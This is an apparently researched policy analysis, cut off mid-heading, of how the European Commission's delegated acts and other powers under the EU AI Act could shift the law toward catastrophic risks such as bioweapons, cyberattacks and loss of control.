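# Redirecting the EU AI Act toward catastrophic risk through delegated acts and other Commission powers

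## What does the AI Act regulate, and what would it mean to redirect it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states, including to companies based elsewhere that offer AI on the EU market. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from national governments, adopted it jointly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law and now does much of the work of applying it.

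Changing an EU law normally requires a new proposal to Parliament and Council, but the legislature gave the Commission a shorter procedure for changing certain parts of the AI Act. The Commission gives two examples in its published Q&A on the Act: the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year, and the threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

The Commission's delegated acts and other powers could matter for catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The legislature wrote most of the Act with other harms in mind. How far the Commission could shift the Act's focus depends first on what it already covers.

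### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems, based on their risks, and another for general-purpose models, based on their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). A model is the trained network, and a system is what someone builds with it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

The Act regulates AI systems mainly according to how they are used. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and, since 2 December 2026, apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Providers may sell high-risk systems only after meeting requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a regulated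 product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The second is that its use appears in Annex III, which groups uses such as CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring under eight area headings. Chatbots and image generators are subject to lighter transparency duties, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. The Act leaves most other systems alone.

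This part of the law relies heavily on what the provider intends the system to do. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines "intended purpose" by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. That definition works well for a credit-scoring tool but badly for a model that can write poetry, debug software and explain virology, since no single purpose describes the model and nobody markets it for its most dangerous use.

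Chapter V of the Act therefore attaches duties to the model, whatever people later build on it. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data, though providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the smaller group of models classed as posing systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

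Membership of that smaller group depends on "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), as explained in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

### How the model rules entered the Act

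The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses and had no chapter on general-purpose models. It followed the pattern of EU product law, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets set requirements before selling it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Parliament and Council were still working on their versions of the AI Act. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that this rise surprised EU legislators. They also point out the legal difficulty that a general-purpose system has no specific purpose by which to assign it to a risk category. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the Act's eventual treatment of these systems as a "parallel governance track" alongside the original classification.

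The position Parliament adopted in June 2023 included rules for general-purpose AI and for foundation models, the term then used for large models with many uses. The Council's version left the regulation of general-purpose AI to later work by the Commission, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *European Parliament Adopts Its Version of AI Act* (2023). If the Council's version had become law, the Commission might have written much of the regime for these models itself. Putting rules in the Act, as Parliament insisted, gave providers firmer duties but also fixed more of the regime in a text that only the legislature can change.

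The rules for AI models nearly failed in the final negotiations. On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy opposed Parliament's approach, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, and favoured self-regulation through codes of conduct. Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, wanted graduated duties with stricter rules for high-impact models. During a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, negotiators provisionally agreed on something close to a Commission compromise between the two, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. They reached full political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

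Public discussion of the deal included fears of catastrophe, though it is hard to say how much they influenced the negotiators. *EU reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by Arab News, linked the extra scrutiny for the most advanced models to researchers' warnings about disinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons.

### Is the Act built around present harms?

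Judged by its bulk, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is mainly a product safety law. Recital 1 lists its purposes as a working internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, support for innovation, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the environment. In the original numbering, the chapter on high-risk systems takes up 44 of the Act's 113 articles (Articles 6 to 49). Chapter V, on general-purpose AI models, has six, and a few articles elsewhere cover supervising and fining model providers. Gstrein and colleagues call the Act a hybrid, with most provisions still directed at product safety, standardisation and consumer protection. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, likewise describe it as a combination of two older traditions of EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights.

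The Act's newest prohibitions also address harms that people already suffer. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adding prohibitions that concern non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They did not change the definition of systemic risk.

Counting articles is a crude measure, however, and the Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than the rest of its text might suggest. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm that has already happened or is "reasonably foreseeable". That harm can be to fundamental rights, public security, safety, public health or society in general. Finally, the risk must be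 able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the many products and services that depend on it.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" mean that an AI-assisted epidemic can be treated as a systemic risk before one happens. Article 3(2) also defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a provider cannot dismiss a disaster merely because it is unlikely. A model that helped someone make a pathogen, or that carried out a cyberattack on hospitals, would fit the definition of systemic risk. The condition about the EU market reflects the law's origin in market regulation and would hardly exclude such events.

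Article 3(65) does not name any particular catastrophe. For that one has to turn to *Recital 110*, as the European Commission publishes it. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they impose no duties of their own. In recital 110 the legislature notes that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to:

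- "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks", including lower barriers to developing or acquiring weapons;
- "offensive cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent";
- models that make copies of themselves or train other models;
- interference with critical infrastructure by models that can use tools or control physical systems.

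The premise that the Act is about present harms is true of its rules on systems but not of its rules on models. The text that the legislature adopted already included the main catastrophic risks that people associate with frontier AI.

Recital 110 also covers harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation, threats to privacy and negative effects on democratic processes, and it does not rank the risks it lists. A regulator could therefore cite it to support focusing entirely on bioweapons or entirely on election interference. The European Commission's own explanations lean toward catastrophic risks. Its question-and-answer document on general-purpose models describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" and gives two examples, lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. These examples show how the Commission reads the term, though a later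 Commission could choose others.

Hacker and colleagues make the opposite objection, that the definition is too narrow. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and a systemic risk must be specific to those capabilities. They see no good reason for this limit. Ordinary models in wide use can also cause widespread disruption through discrimination, manipulation and false output, and the financial regulation from which the concept of systemic risk derives focuses more on interactions between institutions than on the properties of any single one. They think the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, handles systemic risk better because it lists categories of such risk and applies them to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however sophisticated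 the technology.

This criticism seems right for most of the harms that concern them. For catastrophic risk, a definition centred on the frontier has both an advantage and a drawback. It puts the heaviest duties on the developers whose models are most likely to have dangerous new abilities, but "most advanced" is a relative standard. Suppose a model can give real help with a biological weapon in 2026 and ten better models appear in 2027. The older model is as dangerous as before, but its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models, so its provider could argue that the definition no longer covers it. Specialised models are also a problem, since a system that designs proteins and does little else may lack the generality that Article 3(63) requires.

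### What would count as redirection

The Act already covers catastrophic risks, so redirecting it doesn't have to mean extending it to a new subject. Redirecting the Act means changing whom it covers, which risks they must address, or what they must do, so that the law focuses more on catastrophic risk. We can therefore ask three questions about any proposed use of the Commission's powers.

Redirecting the Act could change which developers it covers, which risks they must address, and what they must do. Lowering the compute threshold or designating a particular model would bring in more developers. A provider might have to assess biological misuse and loss of control in every case, or might be free to decide that neither is relevant to its model. Duties range from writing a document to letting outsiders test a model or delaying its release until safeguards work.

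The Act's coverage and its focus on catastrophic risk can change independently. Adding a new kind of recruitment software to Annex III would widen the coverage, but it would not redirect the Act because it has no bearing on catastrophe. Requiring providers of systemic-risk models to guard them against theft by foreign intelligence services would redirect the Act without changing its coverage. A higher compute threshold is harder to classify. If the Commission raised it, the Act would impose its strictest duties on fewer models, but the officials responsible could examine each of them more closely. Whether that moved the law toward catastrophic risk would depend on which models dropped out and what the officials did with their time.

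### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

The EU can change what the Act means for companies in several ways, and they differ in how much they can alter and who has to agree. In descending order of legal strength they are:

1. Legislation: Parliament and Council can rewrite any part of the Act, on a proposal from the Commission.
2. Delegated act: the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of the Act, and either Parliament or Council can veto the result.
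3. Implementing act: the Commission sets uniform conditions for applying the Act, under the control of the member states, without changing its text.
4. Decision on one company: the Commission designates a particular model, orders a provider to act, or imposes a fine.
5. Guidelines: the Commission publishes its interpretation of the Act, which the courts remain free to reject.
6. Code of practice: companies volunteer to follow a document that describes how to meet their duties.
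7. Enforcement priority: the AI Office chooses which providers and which duties to examine first.

Article 3(47) defines the AI Office, which supervises the model rules, as a function of the Commission, and references to the Office in the Act mean the Commission. The Commission therefore holds every instrument on the list that ranks below legislation, except the codes, which it encourages and assesses but companies may decline.

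Delegated acts are the Commission power closest to legislation, because they can change the text of the law. The Commission can adopt them only under the provisions listed in Article 97, most of which concern paperwork, such as the contents of technical documentation or of a declaration of conformity. The provisions clearly relevant to catastrophic risk are Article 7, on the uses in Annex III; Article 51(3), on the compute threshold; and Article 52(4), on the criteria for designating models. The European Union's 2026 amendment added two more powers to the Act, but neither helps with frontier models. One lets the Commission limit duties on high-risk systems where other product laws already provide equivalent protection, and the other lets it update a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

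The same amendment took away some of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts. The original Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code of practice for model providers by implementing act, which would give the code general validity across the EU. Parliament and Council removed that option, stating in recital 41 that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of compliance with the law, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission must now assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment.

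Legal strength is only a rough guide to practical effect. A delegated act that slightly changed a threshold might affect nobody, while a large fine could lead every developer in the market to revise its testing. Enforcement priorities do not change any of the three answers to the redirection questions in law, but they affect which answers a company has reason to worry about.

### When the rules apply

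The legislature staggered the Act's start dates and, in 2026, amended it to postpone a large part. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the amendment.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model rules; most transparency duties |
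| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The Annex III duties were originally due on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. Providers of high-risk systems can show compliance by following these standards, but the two European standards bodies responsible for them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

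That decision had little to do with frontier models, but it means the part of the Act that reaches catastrophic risk will be enforceable sixteen months before the much longer part that most of the drafting was about. The Commission can fine the developer of a frontier model for neglecting systemic risks from August 2026, while the detailed requirements for recruitment software and credit scoring don't take effect until December 2027.

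The Act gives older general-purpose models and high-risk systems more time to comply. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. High-risk systems already on sale when their rules begin to apply generally don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

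## How can the Commission amend a law, and who can stop it?

Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act, but neither has to approve it for it to take effect. The EU treaties limit what the Commission may change through delegated acts, and the AI Act adds further conditions.

### What the treaty allows

*Article 290* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, allows Parliament and Council to let the Commission adopt acts "of general application" that supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of a law (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). An act of general application sets a rule for everyone in a given position. A decision about one company's model is therefore not a delegated act, even if a delegated act sets the criteria for that decision.

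A law that delegates power to the Commission must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. In its *Annexes to COM(2009)673* (2009), the European Commission sorted these into material limits, on what it may change, and temporal limits, on how long it may do so. For the compute threshold, Article 51(3) of the AI Act sets the content (thresholds, benchmarks and indicators) and the objective (keeping the thresholds in line with the state of the art), while Article 97 sets the duration. The Commission would exceed its power if it used a delegated act under Article 51(3) to shorten a reporting deadline, however minor the change. The law's essential elements are also off limits to a delegated act, a rule that Chamon (2021), in *The legal framework for delegated and implementing powers*, distinguishes from the need for a specific grant.

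### What makes an element essential?

The treaty does not define "essential element", so the courts have had to do so. The leading case concerns border patrols at sea.

In April 2010 the Council adopted a decision on patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The Council relied on a power to supplement the Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on crossing external borders. According to Migrants at Sea, a blog on the interception of migrants, the code had no rules on what guards could do to the people or ships they caught. The decision allowed guards to stop, board, search and seize ships, and it gave priority to landing the people on board in the country the ship had left. Parliament challenged the decision in court, arguing that the Council had exceeded this power.

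The Court of Justice agreed and annulled the decision in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012), known as C-355/10 or *Parliament v Council*. It held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. Rules on border guards' enforcement powers met that test because adopting them meant weighing conflicting interests, and the powers could vary a great deal depending on the result. The Court also reasoned that powers to detain people and seize vessels can interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature has to take part.

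The Court held that judges can review what is essential, using objective factors and taking account of the field concerned. It rejected the argument by the Council and the Commission that only the legislature could decide this. The case arose under the procedure that preceded Article 290, but the courts have since applied the same test to delegated acts.

"Political choices" is a vague test, since almost every number in a law reflects a political choice, but some cases under the AI Act are fairly easy. If the Commission used a delegated act to let the AI Office halt training runs, it would be creating a new enforcement power over private companies, much as the Council did over ships, and the Court would very probably annul the act. A delegated act that updates a number Parliament and the Council expressly let the Commission change, for a purpose they named, should survive a challenge.

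A very deep cut in the compute threshold is a harder case. The Commission has the power to change the threshold, but lowering it until nearly every general-purpose model exceeded it would erase the distinction between ordinary and systemic-risk models on which Chapter V rests. A challenger could plausibly argue that the Commission had changed the legislature's choice about who should face the strictest duties.

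### Amending and supplementing

Article 290 separates the power to amend a law from the power to supplement it. The Court explained the difference in March 2016 in *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14), a case about the Connecting Europe Facility, an EU fund for transport, energy and telecommunications networks. The fund's regulation let the Commission adopt delegated acts "detailing" the funding priorities for transport. The Commission did this by adding a new part to an annex of the regulation. Parliament objected that the Commission had amended the law when it had power only to supplement it.

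The Court annulled the act. When the Commission supplements a law, it fills in details that the legislature left open. It must respect everything already in the text, and it must use a separate act so that readers can tell its rules from the legislature's. When it amends a law, it changes or deletes something the legislature wrote, so it need not comply with the element it has power to change. The Commission cannot choose which of these powers it holds.

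Both kinds of power appear in the AI Act. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds but only supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It may therefore replace 10^25 with another number, but any benchmark it adds has to fit the existing definition of high-impact capabilities, including the comparison with the most advanced models. Article 53(5) lets the Commission "detail" how providers measure and calculate certain figures in their documentation, which is the same verb as in the transport case. On the Court's reasoning, the Commission would have to put those methods in a separate act. To change the list of required documentation itself, it could use Article 53(6), which expressly allows amendment.

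### The powers in the AI Act

*Article 97*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists fourteen powers to adopt delegated acts, counting each paragraph separately. Several of these powers concern Annex III systems that are not classed as high-risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task.

| Provision | What the Commission can change | Could it bear on catastrophic risk? |
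|---|---|---|
| 2(13) | Limits duties on high-risk AI in regulated products where product law gives equal protection | No |
| 6(6) | Adds or modifies exemptions from high-risk status | Hardly; mainly narrows coverage |
| 6(7) | Deletes those exemptions | Slightly, for AI in critical infrastructure |
| 7(1) | Adds or modifies high-risk uses in Annex III | Possibly, within the eight listed areas |
| 7(3) | Removes high-risk uses from Annex III | Only by freeing regulators' time |
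| 11(3) | Updates technical documentation for high-risk systems | Hardly |
| 30(2) | Updates codes describing what certification bodies may assess | No |
| 43(5) | Updates procedures for checking high-risk systems | Hardly |
| 43(6) | Extends outside assessment to Annex III areas 2 to 8 | Slightly, for AI in critical infrastructure |
| 47(5) | Updates the declaration that a system complies | No |
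| 51(3) | Changes the compute threshold; adds benchmarks and indicators | Yes, by changing which models the Act covers |
| 52(4) | Specifies and updates the criteria for designating models | Yes, by changing which models the Act covers |
| 53(5) | Sets methods for measuring training compute and energy use | Indirectly, by making figures comparable |
| 53(6) | Changes the documentation that model providers keep | Yes, but only through paperwork |

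Article 53(6) lets the Commission use delegated acts to amend Annex XI, which lists what model providers must document for the AI Office, including the evaluations and adversarial testing of systemic-risk models. The Commission could require fuller records of tests for biological misuse or loss of control if it could tie the change to "evolving technological developments". It could not use this power to make providers run a test, but better records would make it easier for officials to notice a missing or superficial one.

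Article 43(6) could also matter a little, because it covers critical infrastructure, where a failure could hurt many people. Providers of systems in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, currently check their own compliance, but the Commission could require a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, to do some or all of the checking. Before using this power, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies have the capacity to take over.

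The Commission may leave most of these powers unused, but three provisions require it to act. It must adopt acts under Article 2(13) by 2 August 2027. Under Article 6(7), it must delete an exemption when "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that doing so is necessary to maintain protection. Under Article 51(3), it must change the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. This last condition leaves so much to technical judgement that it would be hard to persuade a court to order a change.

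The Commission may not be able to use some of its powers yet. Articles 6, 7 and 11 are in the part of the Act that Parliament and Council postponed in 2026, and the website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest start date for Article 7. Read literally, this means the Commission cannot add to Annex III before then. The literal reading has some support, because the legislature exempted Article 6(5), on guidelines, from the delay and could have exempted the delegated powers too. But Article 97 confers those powers from 1 August 2024, which would make little sense if the Commission could not prepare changes before the rules began to apply. It seems better to read the Act as allowing this preparation now, but waiting would be safer, and the duties for Annex III systems do not start until December 2027 anyway. The Commission can already use its powers over general-purpose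 models in Articles 51 to 53, because Chapter V has applied since August 2025.

### Who can stop a delegated act?

Opposition can begin before the Commission adopts an act. The Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state, who can advise against a draft but cannot block it. Recital 45 of the 2026 amendment also requires that the European Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the national experts, and that their own experts have access to the meetings. The Commission normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public feedback. The commissioners then adopt the act collectively, so those responsible for industry or trade can resist a text the AI Office drafted.

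Once the Commission has adopted the act, it must notify Parliament and the Council immediately. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from one of them is enough to block the act. They can object for purely political reasons, even if the act is lawful, but they have to accept or reject it as a whole and cannot amend it.

Parliament and the Council each need a high majority to object. In Parliament, a majority of all members must vote for the objection, 361 of 720, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against it. The Council needs a qualified majority, and because it is not voting on a Commission proposal, the treaty sets the stricter threshold of at least 72% of member states, or 20 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

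To pass a new law proposed by the Commission, the Council normally needs 15 member states representing 65% of the population, so a large enough minority can block it. Opponents of a delegated act need a majority to stop it, so the Commission could change the compute threshold against the wishes of 19 governments if Parliament did nothing. Parliament is probably the more serious obstacle, since a coalition of its larger political groups could reach the 361 votes needed to object, whereas an objection in the Council needs 20 governments.

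Either institution may also revoke the power at any time, by the same majority. Revocation takes effect the day after publication in the EU's Official Journal, unless the decision sets a later date, but it does not affect delegated acts already in force. If Parliament revoked the power after an act setting a new threshold had taken effect, the new threshold would remain, and the Commission could no longer change it back by delegated act. Opponents who want to keep the old rule therefore need to object to the act in time.

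Parliament, the Council and any member state can also ask the Court of Justice to annul a delegated act, generally within two months of publication. A company can sue only if it shows that the act directly concerns it and needs no further implementing measures. A developer whose model came under the strictest duties because of a lower threshold would have a reasonable case that it meets this test. But suing does not suspend an act unless the Court orders it. In both the border case and the transport case, the Court kept the annulled act in effect for a time so that the institutions could replace it, so a developer could win and still have to comply for some months.

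### A worked calendar

Suppose the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council of a delegated act changing the compute threshold on 1 March 2027. The preparatory dates below are illustrative, since the AI Act sets no minimum time for drafting. The last day of each objection period follows from the EU's general rules for calculating time limits.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November and December 2026 | National experts discuss the draft |
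| 4 January to 1 February 2027 | The public comments on the draft |
| February 2027 | The Commission revises and translates the text |
| 1 March 2027 | The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and Council |
| From 2 March 2027 | The act can enter into force if both have said they will not object |
| 1 June 2027 | The ordinary objection period ends |
| 1 September 2027 | The objection period ends if either institution has extended it |

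The earliest possible date is therefore in early March, though two large institutions would rarely both clear an act within days. If neither objects or asks for more time, the act can enter into force from 2 June. If one of them extends the period, the earliest date becomes 2 September. The Commission also has to publish the act, and an EU regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after publication unless it specifies another date. If the Commission published the act on the first available day and the act specified no date, it would enter into force on 22 June or 22 September. There is no latest date, because the Commission could publish late or choose a later start.

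Parliament does not normally hold plenary sessions in August. If it extended the period in this example, its last realistic chance to object would be in July, so much of the extra time would be of little use.

Article 97 lacks the urgent procedure found in some EU laws, under which a delegated act takes effect at once and lapses if Parliament or Council later objects. If researchers discovered in March that models well below the threshold could help someone build a biological weapon, the Commission would have to wait until June to lower the threshold unless both institutions cleared the change early.

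New legislation isn't always much slower than a delegated act. The Commission proposed the 2026 amendment on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. A delegated act can take more than six months from adoption if Parliament or Council extends the objection period. But the original AI Act took over three years, and the 2026 amendment had an unusually firm deadline because the high-risk rules were about to apply. The more dependable advantage of a delegated act is that the Commission controls the text and doesn't need anyone to vote for it.

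### When the powers come up for renewal

The Commission holds twelve of the fourteen powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The other two, under Articles 2(13) and 30(2), run for five years from 27 July 2026. In both cases the Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the period ends. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends.

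| Step | Twelve original powers | Two powers added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's report due | 1 November 2028 | 27 October 2030 |
| Last day to oppose renewal | 1 May 2029 | 27 April 2031 |
| Period ends or renews | 1 August 2029 | 27 July 2031 |

All the powers over general-purpose models are in the 2029 group. The last day to oppose their renewal falls shortly before the European elections due in June 2029, and Parliament usually holds its last pre-election session in April. The outgoing Parliament will therefore have to decide whether to oppose renewal, about five months after the Commission's report is due. If neither Parliament nor the Council objects, the Commission will keep the powers until August 2034, although the new Parliament could still revoke them.

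## Can the high-risk list be extended to catastrophic uses?

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, or modify existing ones, by delegated act. A new use has to meet two conditions, one about its area and one about its risk. Most of the uses that people associate with catastrophe fail the area condition.

### The area condition and the risk condition

The area condition requires systems to be "intended to be used in any of the areas listed in Annex III", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*. The risk condition requires them to pose a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights at least as great as that from systems already on the list. Both conditions must hold, so a use outside the listed areas stays off the list however dangerous it is.

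The eight areas, with examples of the uses already listed under them, are:

1. Biometrics: identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions.
2. Critical infrastructure: safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
3. Education and vocational training: deciding admissions, detecting cheating in exams.
4. Employment: sorting CVs, deciding on promotion or dismissal.
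5. Essential services and benefits: credit scoring, sorting emergency calls.
6. Law enforcement: assessing the reliability of evidence, profiling suspects.
7. Migration, asylum and border control: examining asylum applications.
8. Justice and democratic processes: helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote.

Most of these uses involve a decision about a particular person. Critical infrastructure is the main exception. *Recital 55*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, states that failures there may endanger life and health "at large scale".

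The area headings in Annex III are broader than the uses listed under them. Point 2, in the version published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, is headed "Critical infrastructure" but names only safety components. Because Article 7 refers to areas, the Commission could add other uses of AI in critical infrastructure, but adding a ninth area would take new legislation.

Catastrophic risks should meet the risk condition more easily, at least in principle. The Act does not say which listed system to compare a new use against, and a use that could kill thousands of people may well pose a greater risk than exam scoring, even if a disaster is unlikely. Providing evidence of the risk is harder. The European Commission claims some discretion in weighing the criteria in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), but it requires "a demonstrable and comparable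 risk", for which technological novelty and public concern are not enough.

### Do the criteria suit rare disasters?

Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it assesses the risk.

| Criterion | Does it suit rare, severe harm? |
|---|---|
| (a) Intended purpose | Poorly; nobody sells a system for causing a disaster |
| (b) Extent of use, actual or likely | Poorly; one malicious user may be enough |
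| (c) Nature and amount of data, especially sensitive personal data | Poorly; a dangerous system may use no personal data |
| (d) Autonomy, and whether a human can override the system | Well |
| (e) Harm already caused, or significant concerns about likely harm | Partly |
| (f) Potential intensity of harm and number of people affected | Well |
| (g) Dependence on the outcome, including inability to opt out | Partly; it fits a blackout better than an attack |
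| (h) Imbalance of power between the deployer and those harmed | Poorly; victims may have no dealings with the deployer |
| (i) Whether people can correct or reverse the outcome | Well; harm to health or safety never counts as easily reversible |
| (j) Benefits of the system | It may weigh against listing a useful research tool |
| (k) Prevention and redress under existing EU law | It may weigh against listing where other laws already apply |

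The deployer, in the Act's vocabulary, is the person or organisation that uses a system professionally, such as a bank that buys credit-scoring software.

Criterion (e) allows the Commission to rely on "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm, supported by reports to national authorities or by other reports, so it does not strictly require that anyone has been harmed. Laboratory tests of a dangerous capability could presumably count as evidence. In practice, the evidence tends to concern harm that has already happened. For its 2026 review, the Commission consulted member states and the public and analysed databases of AI incidents. Those databases can reveal a pattern of unfair dismissals but will contain little about a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out.

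The criteria make listing a catastrophic use awkward to justify, but they don't rule it out. The Commission can list a use without finding that every criterion supports it. It could give most weight to autonomy, potential extent of harm and irreversibility, and a court would probably accept that for a system that could black out a country.

### Exemptions and removals

A system with a use in Annex III can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk. The exemption has four alternative grounds:

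- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- it only prepares for an assessment that matters to a listed use.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides whether an exemption applies, but must document its reasoning before selling the system. It must also enter the system in an EU database, although the European Parliament and Council shortened the required entry in 2026. Keeping a human in the loop does not in itself exempt a system, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

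Under Article 6(6), the Commission can add or modify grounds for exemption if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems covered by Annex III pose no significant risk. No change to the grounds, including a deletion under Article 6(7), may lower the overall level of protection. Deleting a ground would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because a system with enough control to cause one would rarely qualify for an exemption. The law firm McCann FitzGerald similarly says in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that a system that directly protects a power network does more than the minor supporting tasks that Article 6(3) describes.

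The Commission also cannot easily redirect the Act by shortening the list. Article 7(3) allows it to remove a use only if the systems no longer pose any significant risk and the removal would not reduce overall protection under EU law. The Commission therefore could not remove credit scoring just because it considered bioweapons more urgent.

### An agent that runs a power grid

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that balances supply and demand on a national electricity grid and can disconnect districts to prevent a wider collapse. The agent falls within area 2, and a failure in winter could kill people, so it meets both conditions. The Commission might not need to add it, because Annex III already lists safety components in electricity supply.

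According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can qualify as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or because its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation and automation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The grid agent should therefore still be covered even if its provider marketed it purely as a way to save money. The provider could try to rely on recital 7 of the amendment, where the legislature puts more emphasis on the purpose the provider chooses, but a recital cannot override the article.

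The Commission's draft examples give systems more ways to fall outside the critical infrastructure category. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of the Commission's AI Act help desk, treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. The Commission excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances at intervals such as 15 minutes because it sees no direct link to harm, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. McCann FitzGerald points out that the draft also limits the category to systems used by "critical entities", organisations that governments have designated under a separate EU law on essential services.

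A delegated act could cover forecasting by listing AI systems that control a grid or directly inform its operation, whether or not they are safety components. The limit to critical entities comes from the Commission's draft interpretation, so the Commission could relax it in the final guidelines, as far as the word "critical" in the heading allows.

Listing the agent would not put it under the AI Office. The 2026 amendment made the Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but not of systems in area 2. If OpenAI built a grid agent on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent.

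### A tool that designs proteins

A protein-design tool can help chemists find drugs, but it might also help someone create a toxin. The possible harm is severe and irreversible, so the Commission could reasonably argue that the tool meets the risk condition. But it fails the area condition because none of the eight areas covers biology or scientific research. Area 5 includes sorting emergency patients and pricing health insurance, but those uses concern people's access to services, which a protein-design tool doesn't decide.

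Even adding a new area to Annex III might not be enough, because Article 2(6) excludes from the whole Act any AI system or model developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Many biological tools could qualify for that exclusion, although a product sold for routine drug manufacturing would be less likely to. Consultations revealed a need for guidance on the exclusion's limits, according to a document on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange information. Some biological models might instead fall under the rules for general-purpose models, which don't depend on Annex III.

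### An autonomous hacking tool

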